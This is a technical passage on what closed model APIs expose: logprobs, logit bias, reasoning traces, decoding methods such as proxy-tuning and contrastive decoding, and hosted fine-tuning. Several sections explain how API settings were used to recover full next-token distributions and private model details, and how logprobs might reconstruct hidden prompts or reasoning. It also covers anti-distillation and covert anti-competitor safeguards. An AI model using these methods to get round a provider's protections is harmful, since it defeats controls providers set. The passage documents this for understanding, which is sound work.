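Preserved thinking interferes with common ways of running an agent. Scaffolds that trim old tool results, as Lewis's does, summarise old messages, or change the tools partway through all change parts of the conversation that come before later thinking blocks. Anthropic offers replacements for these steps, including server-side compaction. Developers who instead let the API drop the reasoning pay for more output tokens, and their agents may do worse, as GPT-5.6 Sol did on ARC-AGI-3 when the scaffold discarded its reasoning.

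Anthropic puts its classifier's false-positive rate below 0.1%, but an agent may send 60 requests to finish one task. At exactly 0.1%, with independent errors, about 6% of such tasks would be mistakenly blocked at least once. Since 24 September 2026, Anthropic has also charged for blocked requests where the safeguard's error rate is below that threshold, so legitimate customers sometimes pay for the safeguard's mistakes. Anthropic loses revenue too. 许 reports that it turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic from distillers.

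O'Shei objects that customers pay for reasoning tokens and need to read them. The first sign that an agent has gone wrong often appears in its reasoning trace, and without the trace a developer may not notice until the agent has done something destructive.

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it announced safeguards against using the model to develop competing ones (Willison, 2026). Unlike its blocks on distillation, these safeguards are not visible to the user. They reduce the model's effectiveness by changing the prompt, the activations or a small set of added weights. Anthropic estimated that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic. An affected developer who gets poor results cannot easily tell whether the model is weak at the task or the safeguards are the cause.

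None of these controls apply to a teacher whose weights the user holds. The user can see its full reasoning and every token's probability, and can train the student with any of the three losses. But the best open-weight teachers are weaker than the best closed ones, and in Lù and Reddy's experiment the teacher's quality mattered more than the amount of data.

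## Top-k log-probabilities and logit bias

Some APIs let a caller see or shift a small part of the next-token distribution through two settings, top-k logprobs and logit bias. Top-k logprobs are the logarithms of the probabilities of the k most likely tokens at each position in the reply. A logit bias is a number that the caller chooses and the provider's software adds to a token's logit before sampling. OpenAI's chat endpoint reference, *Create chat completion*, lists a maximum k of 20 and a bias range from −100, which should ban a token, to 100, which should force it.

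A caller who asks the toy model for the top two logprobs after "The kettle is" gets −0.41 for "hot" and −1.41 for "on". Raising e to those powers gives probabilities of about 0.67 and 0.24, so all other tokens share the remaining 0.09. Adding a bias of 1 to "on" raises its logit from 1 to 2, the same as that of "hot", and each then has a probability of 0.47.

### A yes/no classification from logprobs

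Suppose a shop wants to pick out the complaints among its incoming messages. It sends each message to a model with the instruction to answer "Yes" for a complaint and "No" otherwise, and asks for the top logprobs of the first token. These are invented results for four messages:

| Message | Logprob of "Yes" | Logprob of "No" | Probability of "Yes" | Likeliest word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Third broken parcel this month." | −0.01 | −4.61 | 0.99 | Yes |
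| "Can you stop the boxes arriving crushed?" | −0.36 | −1.24 | 0.71 | Yes |
| "It came, a bit late, but fine." | −1.95 | −0.16 | 0.14 | No |
| "Thanks, lovely mug." | −5.30 | −0.01 | 0.005 | No |

For the second message, the two logprobs convert to 0.70 and 0.29. They add up to 0.99 because the model gave a little probability to other tokens, such as "It". Dividing 0.70 by 0.99 gives 0.71.

If missing a complaint costs the shop ten times as much as a false alarm, it should flag a message whenever the probability of "Yes" is above 1/11, or about 0.09. This threshold flags the first three messages. A shop that saw only the words would miss the third, and could not tell that the first is a much clearer case than the second.

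The shop could estimate the probabilities by asking repeatedly at a temperature of 1 and counting the answers. About 80 replies would measure the 0.71 with a standard error of 0.05. OpenAI's chat endpoint can return up to 128 replies to one prompt and charges for all the generated tokens, so the shop should pay for the prompt only once. At $3 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens, a million messages with 200-token prompts would cost about $610 with logprobs and $1,560 with 80 one-word replies each. An API that returns one reply per request would charge for the prompt 80 times, bringing the total to about $49,000. Counting also works badly for small probabilities, since telling 0.5% from 1% takes a couple of thousand replies.

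"Yes", "yes" and "Yes" with a space before it may be separate tokens, so the caller has to add up their probabilities. If "No" is missing from the top k, its probability can't be higher than the lowest one returned. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, fill such gaps with that lowest value.

Logprobs also vary between identical requests. Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly sent GPT-4.1 the letter "x" for two weeks, and the logprob of each token fluctuated around an average. One cause is that the provider processes requests in batches, and the others in a batch slightly affect the arithmetic. Another is that successive requests may go to different hardware. A message close to the threshold can therefore be flagged on one run and passed on the next.

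A score of 0.71 is the probability that the model writes "Yes". It is the chance that the message is a complaint only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that about 71% of messages with that score are complaints. The shop can check this on a few hundred messages that staff have already sorted, or use those messages to find the threshold that works best.

### Forced choice, ranking and prompt search

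Logit bias can restrict a model to a list of answers. If a caller adds 100 to the logits of "A", "B", "C" and "D", the gaps between those four logits stay the same and every other token becomes practically impossible. In the toy model, adding 100 to "on" and "blue" removes "hot" and leaves the two with probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27, the same ratio as before. The bias applies to every token of the reply, so the caller should limit the reply to one token and use single letters to stand for longer answers.

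Many APIs can now do this without logit bias, by making the reply follow a format the caller defines. Google's *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, a guide to logprobs, uses such a format to make the model label a lukewarm sentence about a restaurant "Positive", "Negative" or "Neutral".

Forcing a model to choose from a fixed set of answers can hide that none of them fits. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.02 to "A", 0.001 to each of the other three letters, and the rest to words that would begin an objection to the question. If the model is forced to pick a letter, the probability of "A" rises to 87%. Logprobs from an unforced request would show that all four letters were unlikely.

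A bias can also act as a threshold. Adding 2.3 to the logit of "Yes" multiplies its odds against "No" by ten. At temperature 0, the model always writes its most likely token, so it then answers "Yes" whenever the original probability of "Yes" was above 0.09. The shop can apply its rule using only sampled words, but it has to set the threshold before sending the message, and it gets back a decision with no score.

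Log-probabilities let a caller rank search results. If a search program returns fifty documents, the caller can ask the model whether each one answers the question, then sort them by the probability of "Yes". The yes-or-no answers alone would only divide the documents into two groups.

For longer answers, callers often average the logprobs of all the tokens. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, the average logprob is −0.13. A low average can mean that the model was unsure of the facts, or that there were many equally good ways to phrase the answer. In the OpenAI forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a developer describes using logprobs to measure confidence in answers based on retrieved documents.

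These APIs return logprobs only for tokens the model generated. A caller can't submit finished replies and get their probabilities, which on-policy distillation needs to score a student model's text.

Logprobs also make prompt search easier, because they show improvements too small to change any answer. For example, a new prompt might raise the probability of the right answer from 0.20 to 0.45 on ten of 50 yes/no practice questions and change nothing else. At a temperature of 0, the model still gets all ten wrong, so its accuracy stays the same. But the average logprob of the right answer across all 50 questions rises by 0.16, which is evidence that the search should continue in that direction. Sun and colleagues' black-box tuning relied on this kind of signal.

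Twenty logprobs are too few for methods that adjust every token of a reply by comparing two models' full distributions, such as proxy-tuning and contrastive decoding.

### Reading the probability or asking for it

A caller who can't get logprobs can ask the model to state its confidence. In the judge experiments by Kwok and colleagues, token probabilities beat written scores by about 5 points, perhaps only by breaking ties.

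The extra resolution matters a lot when a caller ranks fifty documents on a five-point scale, since many would otherwise tie, but much less when the caller only needs to sort clear cases from doubtful ones.

A caller can also combine a model's stated confidence with its token probabilities by taking a weighted average. Suppose a model asked for its confidence gives "90" a probability of 0.6, "80" 0.3 and "70" 0.1. It will usually write "90", but the weighted average is 85, and that average can change even when the written number doesn't.

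Logprobs are a weak guide to answers that follow long reasoning, as Iwase and colleagues found on science questions. They suit questions that a model answers immediately in one token, such as the shop's.

### How the two settings revealed the whole distribution

OpenAI's API used to add the caller's logit bias before calculating the logprobs it returned. Callers could therefore find the probability of any token, including ones far outside the top k.

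The method relies on odds, which are a token's probability divided by the probability of everything else. Adding b to a token's logit multiplies its odds by e^b and leaves the other tokens' scores alone. If the token's true probability is p and the API returns p′ after the bias, then

p′ / (1 − p′) = e^b × p / (1 − p)

and solving for p gives

p = p′ / (e^b (1 − p′) + p′)

Suppose the toy model's API returns the log-probability of only the most likely token. To find the probability of "blue", normally the least likely token, the caller adds a bias of 5 to its logit. "Blue" is now the most likely token, with p′ = 0.936. Since e^5 is 148.4, the formula gives 0.936 / (148.4 × 0.064 + 0.936), which is 0.09, the true value.

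As Finlayson showed in *Obtaining logprobs from an LLM API*, a caller can do this for k tokens at once by giving them all the same bias. If their returned probabilities add up to S, the true probability of each is

p = p′ / (e^b (1 − S) + S)

For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that takes 20,000 calls for one position in one reply if k is 5, and 5,000 if k is 20.

Most of the probability usually lies in a few tokens, so Finlayson also gave a shorter method. The caller uses a negative bias to lower the tokens whose probabilities are already known, so that the next k appear, and then corrects for the change. If the bias is strong enough to ban the known tokens, the caller multiplies the returned probabilities by 1 minus the known tokens' total probability. Banning "hot" makes the toy model return 0.73 for "on" and 0.27 for "blue", and multiplying by 0.33 gives 0.24 and 0.09. Collecting the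 top 100 tokens five at a time takes 20 calls.

Either setting alone reveals less. Logprobs cover only the top k tokens. With logit bias and sampled text, a caller can roughly estimate a rare token's probability. For example, a bias of 13.8 raises a one-in-a-million token to about even odds, so it appears in about half of the replies, and the caller can divide the measured odds by e^13.8 to recover the original odds. This takes hundreds of replies, while the two settings together give the exact figure in one call.

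In 2024, Finlayson et al. and Carlini et al. used logprobs to extract private details of models behind APIs. According to Chauvin et al., these details included the length of the activation lists and the layer that turns the final activations into logits. OpenAI has since changed its API to return logprobs calculated before applying the logit bias, so the formulas that rely on biased logprobs no longer work there.

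### Who returns logprobs in late 2026

In December 2025, Chauvin and colleagues reported a survey of OpenRouter, a gateway to models from more than 60 providers. Of its 813 endpoints, 710 replied to a one-letter prompt, and 164 of those (23%) returned logprobs when asked. These endpoints served every available xAI model, several OpenAI models such as the GPT-4.1 series, and open-weight models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, DeepSeek and Mistral families. Fireworks AI and Azure returned 5 logprobs per token, xAI returned 8, and the other providers returned 20.

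Since then, the newest closed models have mostly stopped returning log-probabilities. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the logprob settings unless the reasoning effort is "none", which GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and the newer generation don't accept. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* tells developers to use "low" instead and leave out the logprob settings. Neither guide lists logit bias among the settings to remove, although the reference page warns that support varies by model.

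xAI supports logprobs only on models older than Grok 4.20, according to xAI's *Chat Completions*, and doesn't support logit bias at all. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes an endpoint that accepts requests written for OpenAI's API. It ignores both settings, and the logprobs field in its replies is always empty.

Google's position is less clear, because much of the information comes from its developer forum. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a user reported that logprobs for two Gemini 3-series previews had suddenly stopped working on Google's cloud platform, and a second user lost them on Gemini 2.5 as well. J_Kvt later reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* that they worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash but not on Gemini 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash. The reply was that the 3.X models intentionally no longer return them. Another user notes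 in *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)* that Google's newer API has no fields for requesting them.

| Models | Logprobs per token | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | none | documentation |
| OpenAI GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, reasoning on | none | documentation |
| The same three OpenAI models, reasoning off | up to 20 | documentation |
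| OpenAI GPT-4.1 | up to 20 | 2025 survey |
| Google Gemini 3.x | none | forum reply |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Flash | up to 20 | Google's guide and a user's test |
| Anthropic Claude | none | documentation |
| xAI Grok 4.20 and newer | none | documentation |
| Older xAI models | up to 8 | documentation |
| Hosted open-weight models | 5 or 20 at some hosts, none at others | 2025 survey |
| Held weights | every token in the vocabulary | – |

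Models don't always behave as documented. In the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users tested several models with reasoning off. GPT-5.1 returned up to five logprobs per token. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 returned one, and gave a server error when asked for two or more. According to a later post, GPT-5.4 returned 20 while GPT-5.4 mini still failed. One logprob is enough for the shop's two-way classifier, since the probability of the other answer is roughly 1 minus that of the first. With five categories, the caller wouldn't know how the remaining probability was split among the other four.

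xAI's newer models ignore the request without an error. A program written for an older Grok model would keep running after an upgrade, but without scores, and its owner might not notice for some time.

Callers who need logprobs are therefore mostly limited to smaller closed models with reasoning off, older closed models, and open-weight models. For an open-weight model, the choice of host matters because one host may offer 20 logprobs and another none for the same weights. Chauvin and colleagues want users to press hosts to offer logprobs, partly because they can help detect when a host has quietly changed a model.

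### Why reasoning models withhold them

The error message quoted in the OpenAI thread is "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". OpenAI's guides don't explain why. Every model computes logits for every token it writes, so the cause isn't a missing calculation. OpenAI returns logprobs from GPT-6.1 Terra only when reasoning is off.

The most likely reason is that logprobs could leak the hidden reasoning. Logprobs for the reasoning tokens would come with the tokens, and so reveal the text. Logprobs for the visible answer are also risky. Chauvin and colleagues cite work from 2023 that used logprobs to reconstruct a hidden prompt. A similar attack might recover parts of the reasoning, because it is also earlier text that shapes the answer. Logprobs would also give anyone distilling the model a richer training signal than text alone.

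The 2024 extraction of model details is a weaker explanation for this rule. If OpenAI mainly wanted to protect its final layer, it would have the same reason to withhold logprobs when reasoning is off. The extraction may explain some of the caution about the largest models, where callers can't turn reasoning off.

OpenAI may also see little value in offering logprobs, since they are a poor indicator of whether an answer reached by reasoning is right. According to the same guides, OpenAI has withdrawn temperature and a related sampling setting, so it may want to control how its reasoning models sample. One user in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* guessed that OpenAI had been running a separate calculation to keep sensitive tokens out of the logprobs and decided to drop the feature.

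The developer in that thread lost the confidence scores when they moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5 mini, and asked what else could provide them. One option is to use a model that still returns logprobs when its reasoning is turned off, though that model may be worse at the task. Another is to have a second model read the first model's answer and use the second model's probabilities, as Kwok and colleagues did with GPT-5.5.

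The developer could also count repeated answers, but this becomes expensive when each one follows a long hidden trace. If the model writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning before each "Yes" or "No", 80 replies use about 80,000 output tokens. At $12 per million, classifying each message costs the shop nearly a dollar, compared with $0.0006 for a single token with its logprobs. Because the model reasons afresh in each reply, the count shows how much its answer varies between traces, which a single reply's logprobs can't. If 56 of the 80 traces end in "Yes", the model's reasoning often leads it to different answers, even if it was almost certain at the end of each trace.

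## Decoding methods that need the full next-token distribution

Top-k logprobs give a caller part of the next-token distribution, but the provider's software still draws the token. Anyone who runs the model can change the probabilities before each draw. Decoding methods that do this don't change the weights, and they usually combine the distributions of two or more models at every step.

### Contrastive decoding

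Contrastive decoding runs a strong model, the "expert", alongside a much weaker one, the "amateur", and favours tokens that the expert scores much higher than the amateur does. Small models tend to produce generic words and repetition, so subtracting the amateur's scores from the expert's should leave more of what only the expert has learned.

In the original version, a token's score is its logprob under the expert minus its logprob under the amateur, and the method picks the token with the highest score. Suppose the expert is the toy model, with logits of 2, 1 and 0 for "hot", "on" and "blue", and the amateur's logits are 2, 0 and 0. The scores are −0.17, 0.83 and −0.17, so the method picks "on", even though "hot" has the highest logprob under the expert.

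Subtraction can also pick nonsense. If the expert gives "Tuesday" a probability of one in 10,000 and the amateur one in a million, "Tuesday" beats every sensible word. The method therefore first drops any token whose expert probability is below some fraction, such as a tenth, of the top token's. The version in *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) also keeps more of the expert's own judgment:

new logit = (1 + β) × expert logit − β × amateur logit

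With β set to 1, the toy logits become 2, 2 and 0, and the probability of "on" rises from 0.24 to 0.47.

*Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) paired a model of 13 billion weights with one of 125 million. This method produced better news, stories and encyclopedia text than four standard decoding methods, on both human ratings and automatic measures. *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2023) reported that the method helped LLaMA-65B, an early open model from Meta, outperform GPT-3.5 on school mathematics.

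*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists three drawbacks of contrasting an expert model with a separate amateur: two models have to be run, a cut-off has to be tuned, and the results depend on the choice of amateur. Newer methods often use a weakened copy of the expert instead. According to *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, one of these methods weakens the expert by randomly switching off parts of it or storing its weights less precisely, which requires access to the weights.

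Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking by Subtraction*, weakened only the input. When the model becomes unsure of its next token, their software reruns it on a copy of the text with placeholders in place of the tokens it was confident about, then subtracts the result from the original prediction. This raised Qwen3-14B from 68.8% to 73.8% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. However, Tang and colleagues had tuned the settings on that competition, and the same model gained only about 2 points on each of three others.

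Some of the gains from contrastive decoding may come from the cut-off rather than the contrast. Models that read images sometimes describe objects that aren't there, and several contrastive methods claim to reduce this. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) traced nearly all of the reported gains in one kind of test to the cut-off. In *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) then replaced the amateur's correction with random noise of the same size and got scores at least as good. The cut-off had moved sampling towards greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token.

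This explanation does not fit the 2023 reasoning results, because the baseline there was already greedy decoding. It could account for part of the gain Tang and colleagues found, since their baseline sampled at a temperature of 0.6 and subtraction also concentrates the probabilities.

### Proxy-tuning

Proxy-tuning moves the effect of training from a small model to a large one without training the large one. It needs a small model in two versions, before and after the training, and applies this rule at every token:

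new logits = large model + (tuned small model − untuned small model)

Suppose the large model gives "hot", "on" and "blue" logits of 2, 1 and 0. The tuned small model gives them 1, 2 and 0, and the untuned small model gives them 1, 0 and 0. Tuning raised the small model's logit for "on" by 2 and did not change the others. Adding that difference to the large model's logits gives 2, 3 and 0, which raises the probability of "on" from 0.24 to 0.71.

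Liu, Han and colleagues introduced the method in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (2024), using Meta's Llama 2 models. They steered the untuned 70-billion-weight model with the 7-billion-weight model and its chat version. On average over five measures, this closed 88% of the gap between the untuned 70-billion-weight model and its own chat version. The steered model produced no more toxic text than the 70-billion-weight chat version and beat it on an open-ended test of truthfulness, but closed only about half of the gap on school mathematics.

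Proxy-tuning changed the most likely token at 14% to 25% of positions. The changes were concentrated in reasoning steps and in stock openings such as "There is no scientific", which fits the view that tuning mostly affects how a model answers.

Later work applied the rule to reasoning. In *RAST*, Ouyang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) transferred the effect of reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, having found that a model without this training already ranks the trained model's next token first at more than 95% of positions, so only a few tokens need to change. *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2025) used a 1.5-billion-weight reasoning model to steer a 32-billion-weight model. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used a pair of 1-billion-weight models to steer an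 8-billion-weight Llama model from a different family.

| Study and test | Large model alone | Tuned small model alone | Combination | Large model trained directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, school mathematics (70B and 7B) | 9.6% | 23.0% | 32.0% | 51.8% |
| Liu, coding (13B and 7B) | 33.7% | 68.9% | 65.7% | 78.6% |
| Ouyang, MATH500 (32B and 14B) | 68.6% | 78.2% | 80.7% | 81.3% |
| Ouyang, AIME 2024 (32B and 14B) | 3.3% | 14.4% | 18.3% | 27.6% |
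| Zhang, AIME 2025 (32B and 1.5B) | 8.3% | 18.8% | 19.2% | 35.0% |
| Zhang, LiveCodeBench (32B and 1.5B) | 48.3% | 36.2% | 54.1% | 75.4% |
| Hayase, school mathematics (8B and 1B) | 55.3% | 51.9% | 76.6% | – |

The second column matters as much as the first. On MATH500, Ouyang and colleagues' combination recovers almost all of the gain from direct training, but it beats the 14B model by only 2.5 points and runs 60 billion weights instead of 14 billion. On coding, Liu and colleagues' small model did better by itself than in their combination.

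The largest gain over both parts, 21 points, came from pairing a capable but untuned model with a tiny one that had learned to follow instructions. The strongest closed models have already had extensive post-training, so they more closely resemble a 32B model that Zhang and colleagues steered, which could already reason at length. Its scores rose from 45.8% to 47.5% on AIME 2024 and from 35.0% to 37.9% on AIME 2025.

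Running the three models one after another made Liu and colleagues' system about 1.5 times slower at 70B and 2.4 times slower at 13B. Running them in parallel removed most of the delay but took three GPUs instead of one.

Someone who can train the large model has better options. A LoRA adapter on the 70B model scored 75.3% on trivia questions and 63.0% on school mathematics, compared with 62.7% and 53.9% for proxy-tuning, but it took 15 times as long to train as the 7B model. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) trained the difference between the two small models into the larger one in about four hours on eight GPUs, after which only the larger model has to run. *Rethinking Relative Policy Differences Transfer of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) found that pairs differing only in size passed on much less than pairs in which one model had been trained for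 the task.

### Averaging several models

A simpler combination averages the models' probabilities and draws the next token from the average. If the toy model gives "on" 0.24 and a second model gives it 0.80, an equally weighted average gives it 0.52.

*Rethinking LLM Ensembling from the Perspective of Mixture Models* (Fu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) showed that sampling doesn't require computing this average. The software can instead pick one of the models at random for each token and sample the token from that model alone. In the example, half the draws produce "on" with probability 0.24 and half with probability 0.80, so the overall probability is still 0.52. The method matched the accuracy of ordinary averaging and ran 1.8 to 2.7 times as fast as running the models in turn. It doesn't work for greedy decoding, which needs to know which token has the highest average probability.

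The gains from averaging are small. A general model and a mathematics model from the Qwen family together scored 83.1% on school mathematics, compared with 79.8% for the better model alone, but scored slightly lower than the better model on general knowledge. Averaging three unrelated chat models gained about 1 point. Fu and colleagues reported these results for the best mixing weights they found, so a user who has to choose the mixing weights in advance may gain less. Hayase and colleagues averaged three small models on seven tasks and beat the best single model on five of them, by at most 3 points.

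### Matching vocabularies

Like distillation on full probabilities, all of these sums need the models' lists of scores to cover the same tokens in the same order. Liu and colleagues therefore required the models to share a vocabulary, but they could come from different model families.

Zhang and colleagues worked around this by matching each token to the most similarly spelled one in the other vocabulary. Their Qwen-based guide improved large models from three other families, in one case by 25.9 points on mathematics problems. Wicks, Ravisankar and colleagues (2025), in *Token-level Ensembling of Models with Different Vocabularies*, instead let each model keep its own tokens but required the text they spell to agree, which often improved machine translation.

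Hayase and colleagues converted every model to predict one byte at a time, which in English is roughly one letter. If a model gives "hot" a probability of 0.60 and "heavy" 0.07, and no other likely token starts with "h", the next byte is "h" with a probability of about 0.67. Any model can produce these byte probabilities, whatever its vocabulary.

The conversion also has to handle text that ends partway through a word. After "Hello", the small model OLMo2-1B gives " world" a probability of about 3%. After "Hello wor", it gives "ld" only 0.05%, because " world" was always a single token in its training data. A program that passes unfinished text from one model to another has this problem whenever the text stops inside a word.

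### Trying it through an API

A customer could have the small models' weights and access only the large model through an API. If the API still returns the top 20 logprobs, those provide most of what these methods use.

Contrastive decoding loses the least when only a short list of top tokens is available. With a cut-off of one tenth of the top token's probability, at most 20 tokens can pass whenever the expert's top token has a probability above one third, so a top-20 list contains every candidate. The amateur can be a small open-weight model that the customer runs. Averaging models' predictions also works with short lists. Fu and colleagues used only each model's top 5 or top 10 tokens, and the top 10 was not consistently better.

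Proxy-tuning loses more, because it can promote a token that the large model considers very unlikely. Liu and colleagues' mathematics model had learned to put four hash signs before its final answer, and the steered 70B model did so more than 99.7% of the time. An untuned model might not have that symbol in its top 20. The caller can tell when the list is long enough. If the top token has a probability of 0.9 and the twentieth 0.0001, any missing token's logit is at least 9.1 below the top token's, so only a very large shift could put it first.

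The main obstacle is that the large model has to continue from the token the caller chooses. After the caller combines the scores and draws each token, it has to send a new request containing the prompt and the reply so far. For a 1,000-token prompt and a 500-token reply, the caller sends about 625,000 input tokens over 500 requests. At the earlier assumed prices of $3 and $12 per million input and output tokens, that costs about $1.88, compared with $0.009 for one ordinary request. A discount for repeated text would lower the cost, but the reply would still take over four minutes if each request took half a second.

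Many chat endpoints don't support decoding one token per request, because they start a new turn with each request and don't continue a partial reply. A reasoning model might also start its reasoning over before every token.

Liu and colleagues hit this limit when they tried proxy-tuning on GPT-3.5, whose API then returned only five logprobs. They had to restrict the test to multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single letter, and the questions covered news from after GPT-3.5's training data ended. They trained a 7B Llama model on articles about the news, then added the resulting change in its scores for A, B, C and D to GPT-3.5's scores. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 54.2% to 56.5%.

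The articles came from searches on the test questions, so the trained model had an advantage that ordinary news training would not give. A customer with those articles could also have pasted them into the prompt, which needs no logprobs.

For one-token answers, logit bias can do the addition without any logprobs. If a request sets a bias of 2 for "on", the provider's software changes the logits from 2, 1 and 0 to 2, 3 and 0, which is the proxy-tuned result. Proxy-tuning needs a different bias at each position, so longer answers still take one request per token.

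Text can provide some of the same guidance. In *Allspark* (2026), a small trained model and a stronger frozen one take turns writing a shared chain of reasoning. The method doesn't need token probabilities and makes far fewer than one request per token. It does need a strong model that will continue reasoning written by another model, and the experiments used open-weight models.

### Speculative decoding

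Speculative decoding uses the same distributions, but it speeds up a model without improving its output. A small draft model writes a few tokens ahead, and the large model checks them in a single run, which takes about as long as writing one token. The software keeps the draft tokens before the first one that fails the check.

The check makes the output follow the large model's distribution. Suppose the draft model gives "hot", "on" and "blue" probabilities of 0.50, 0.20 and 0.30, and the large model gives 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The software always accepts "hot" and "on", because the draft model proposes them less often than the large model would. It accepts "blue" 30% of the time, since 0.09 is 30% of 0.30. When it rejects "blue", which happens in 21% of draws, it picks "hot" or "on" in proportion to their shortfalls of 0.17 and 0.04. The final probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, the same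 as the large model's.

The speed depends on how often the two models agree. *TriSpec* (2026) found that a 1.7-billion-weight Qwen model predicted a larger model's next token 82% of the time, compared with 68% for a tiny draft network. If the draft model proposes four tokens at a time and each match is independent, an 82% rate yields about 3.5 tokens for each run of the large model, and a 68% rate about 2.7.

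A provider can run speculative decoding on its own servers, and the customer sees only faster replies. A user who runs the models can also use it to speed up slower methods such as contrastive decoding. In *Decoupled Contrastive Decoding via Expert-Aligned Drafting* (2026), the draft model imitates only the expert model, and the amateur model is used when the drafted tokens are checked.

### Constrained output

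Constrained decoding forces a reply to follow a grammar, such as that of a data format. Before each token, the software sets the logits of all tokens the grammar doesn't allow to minus infinity. After "2026-" in a date field, for example, only digits are allowed. Liu and colleagues used a minimal version in their coding tests, banning "pass" and "...", which Python accepts as placeholders for unwritten code.

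The allowed tokens change at every step, so APIs that let the caller define a reply's format compute them on the provider's side. Constrained output therefore works through an ordinary API even though it edits the whole next-token distribution. It guarantees only the format of a reply, not the quality of its content, so it helps most when a program would otherwise reject incorrectly formatted replies.

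### Renting a machine instead

Providers could offer contrastive decoding or proxy-tuning in the same way, but anyone can already use these methods by renting a server, loading open-weight models and changing the decoding code. Ouyang and colleagues ran their experiments with a modified version of the serving program vLLM on one machine with eight GPUs.

One pass through the 500 problems of MATH500 took about half an hour. At an assumed rent of $1 an hour per GPU, that is $4, or less than a cent per problem. The user still has to keep several models in memory and maintain the modified code, and the large model must have public weights. To steer GPT-6.2 Astra this way, a customer would need OpenAI to run the decoding step.

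## Supervised fine-tuning through a provider's endpoint

Training is one calculation that providers already run on closed models for their customers. In supervised fine-tuning, the customer supplies example answers, and the provider computes the gradients and keeps the weights. The loss is the same as in distillation on a teacher's text.

### From uploaded examples to a model name

Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models on its own cloud, and Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* describes a typical job:

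1. The customer writes a file of sample conversations, each ending with the reply the model should give. Microsoft requires at least 10 and suggests starting with 50 good ones, though hundreds or thousands work better.
2. The customer uploads the file, and Microsoft's software checks its format and size.
3. The customer picks a model and a training method. Three settings are optional: the number of epochs (passes through the examples), the batch size (examples per update) and a multiplier on the learning rate (the size of each update).
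4. Microsoft trains the model, which takes minutes to hours, and saves a checkpoint after each epoch. The last three stay available, in case the final one has fitted the examples too closely.
5. Microsoft runs safety evaluations, which even a checkpoint from a paused job must go through before the customer can use it.
6. The customer deploys a checkpoint and calls it by name, like any other model.

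Google's process is similar. According to Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*, a finished job returns a model name and an endpoint address. Google customers can copy a tuned model between regions, and Microsoft customers can copy one between accounts, but neither company gives them the weights.

### What a LoRA adapter changes

Microsoft trains with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. Many of a model's weights sit in large square tables called matrices. If W is one of these, the tuned model uses

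W + B × A

where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, which makes 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 1, B is a single column and A a single row. Each weight in W then changes by one number from B times one number from A, so 8,192 trained numbers set 16.8 million changes. The changes have to follow a simple pattern, because every row shifts in the same proportions. A rank of 16 adds up sixteen such patterns and takes 131,072 numbers, still under 1% of the original matrix.

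Training an adapter still requires backpropagation through the whole model, so a customer can't do it without the base weights. The adapter also can't be used without them. Providers benefit because many customers can share one copy of the base model, with a small adapter for each.

Google also tunes Gemini with adapters and lets customers choose an "adapter size", which is probably the rank. Google Cloud allowed sizes of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only up to 8 for the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI had not disclosed whether its service used LoRA when *FineTuneBench* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested it.

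### Training on preferences

Some goals, such as a pleasant tone, are easier to recognise than to demonstrate. For these, the customer can upload pairs of replies to the same prompt and mark which one is better. Microsoft uses direct preference optimization (DPO), whose loss for each pair is

−log σ(β × (rise of the better reply − rise of the worse reply))

A reply's "rise" is the increase in its total logprob since training began. σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how quickly the loss's effect on the model weakens as the gap between the two rises grows. At the start, both rises are 0 and the loss is 0.69. If the better reply's logprob has gone from −40 to −38 and the worse one's from −35 to −36, the rises are 2 and −1, so the gap is 3. With β at 0.1, the loss is 0.55.

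The customer sends only text. The provider computes the logprobs of replies that the model did not write, which ordinary chat endpoints don't offer. Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* recommends one or two epochs of ordinary supervised tuning on the better replies, followed by preference tuning from that checkpoint.

### What the customer controls

| Choice | Through an endpoint | With held weights |
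|---|---|---|
| Examples | customer, within size limits and safety checks | user |
| Epochs and learning rate | customer | user |
| Size of the adapter | customer at Google, up to a limit; no setting at Microsoft | user, who can also train every weight |
| Loss function | choice of the provider's methods | anything the user can write |
| Which layers to train | provider | user |
| Training code and gradients | provider | user |
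| Hidden reasoning | left out of supervised tuning at Google | user can train on full traces |
| Result | a name to call | a file |

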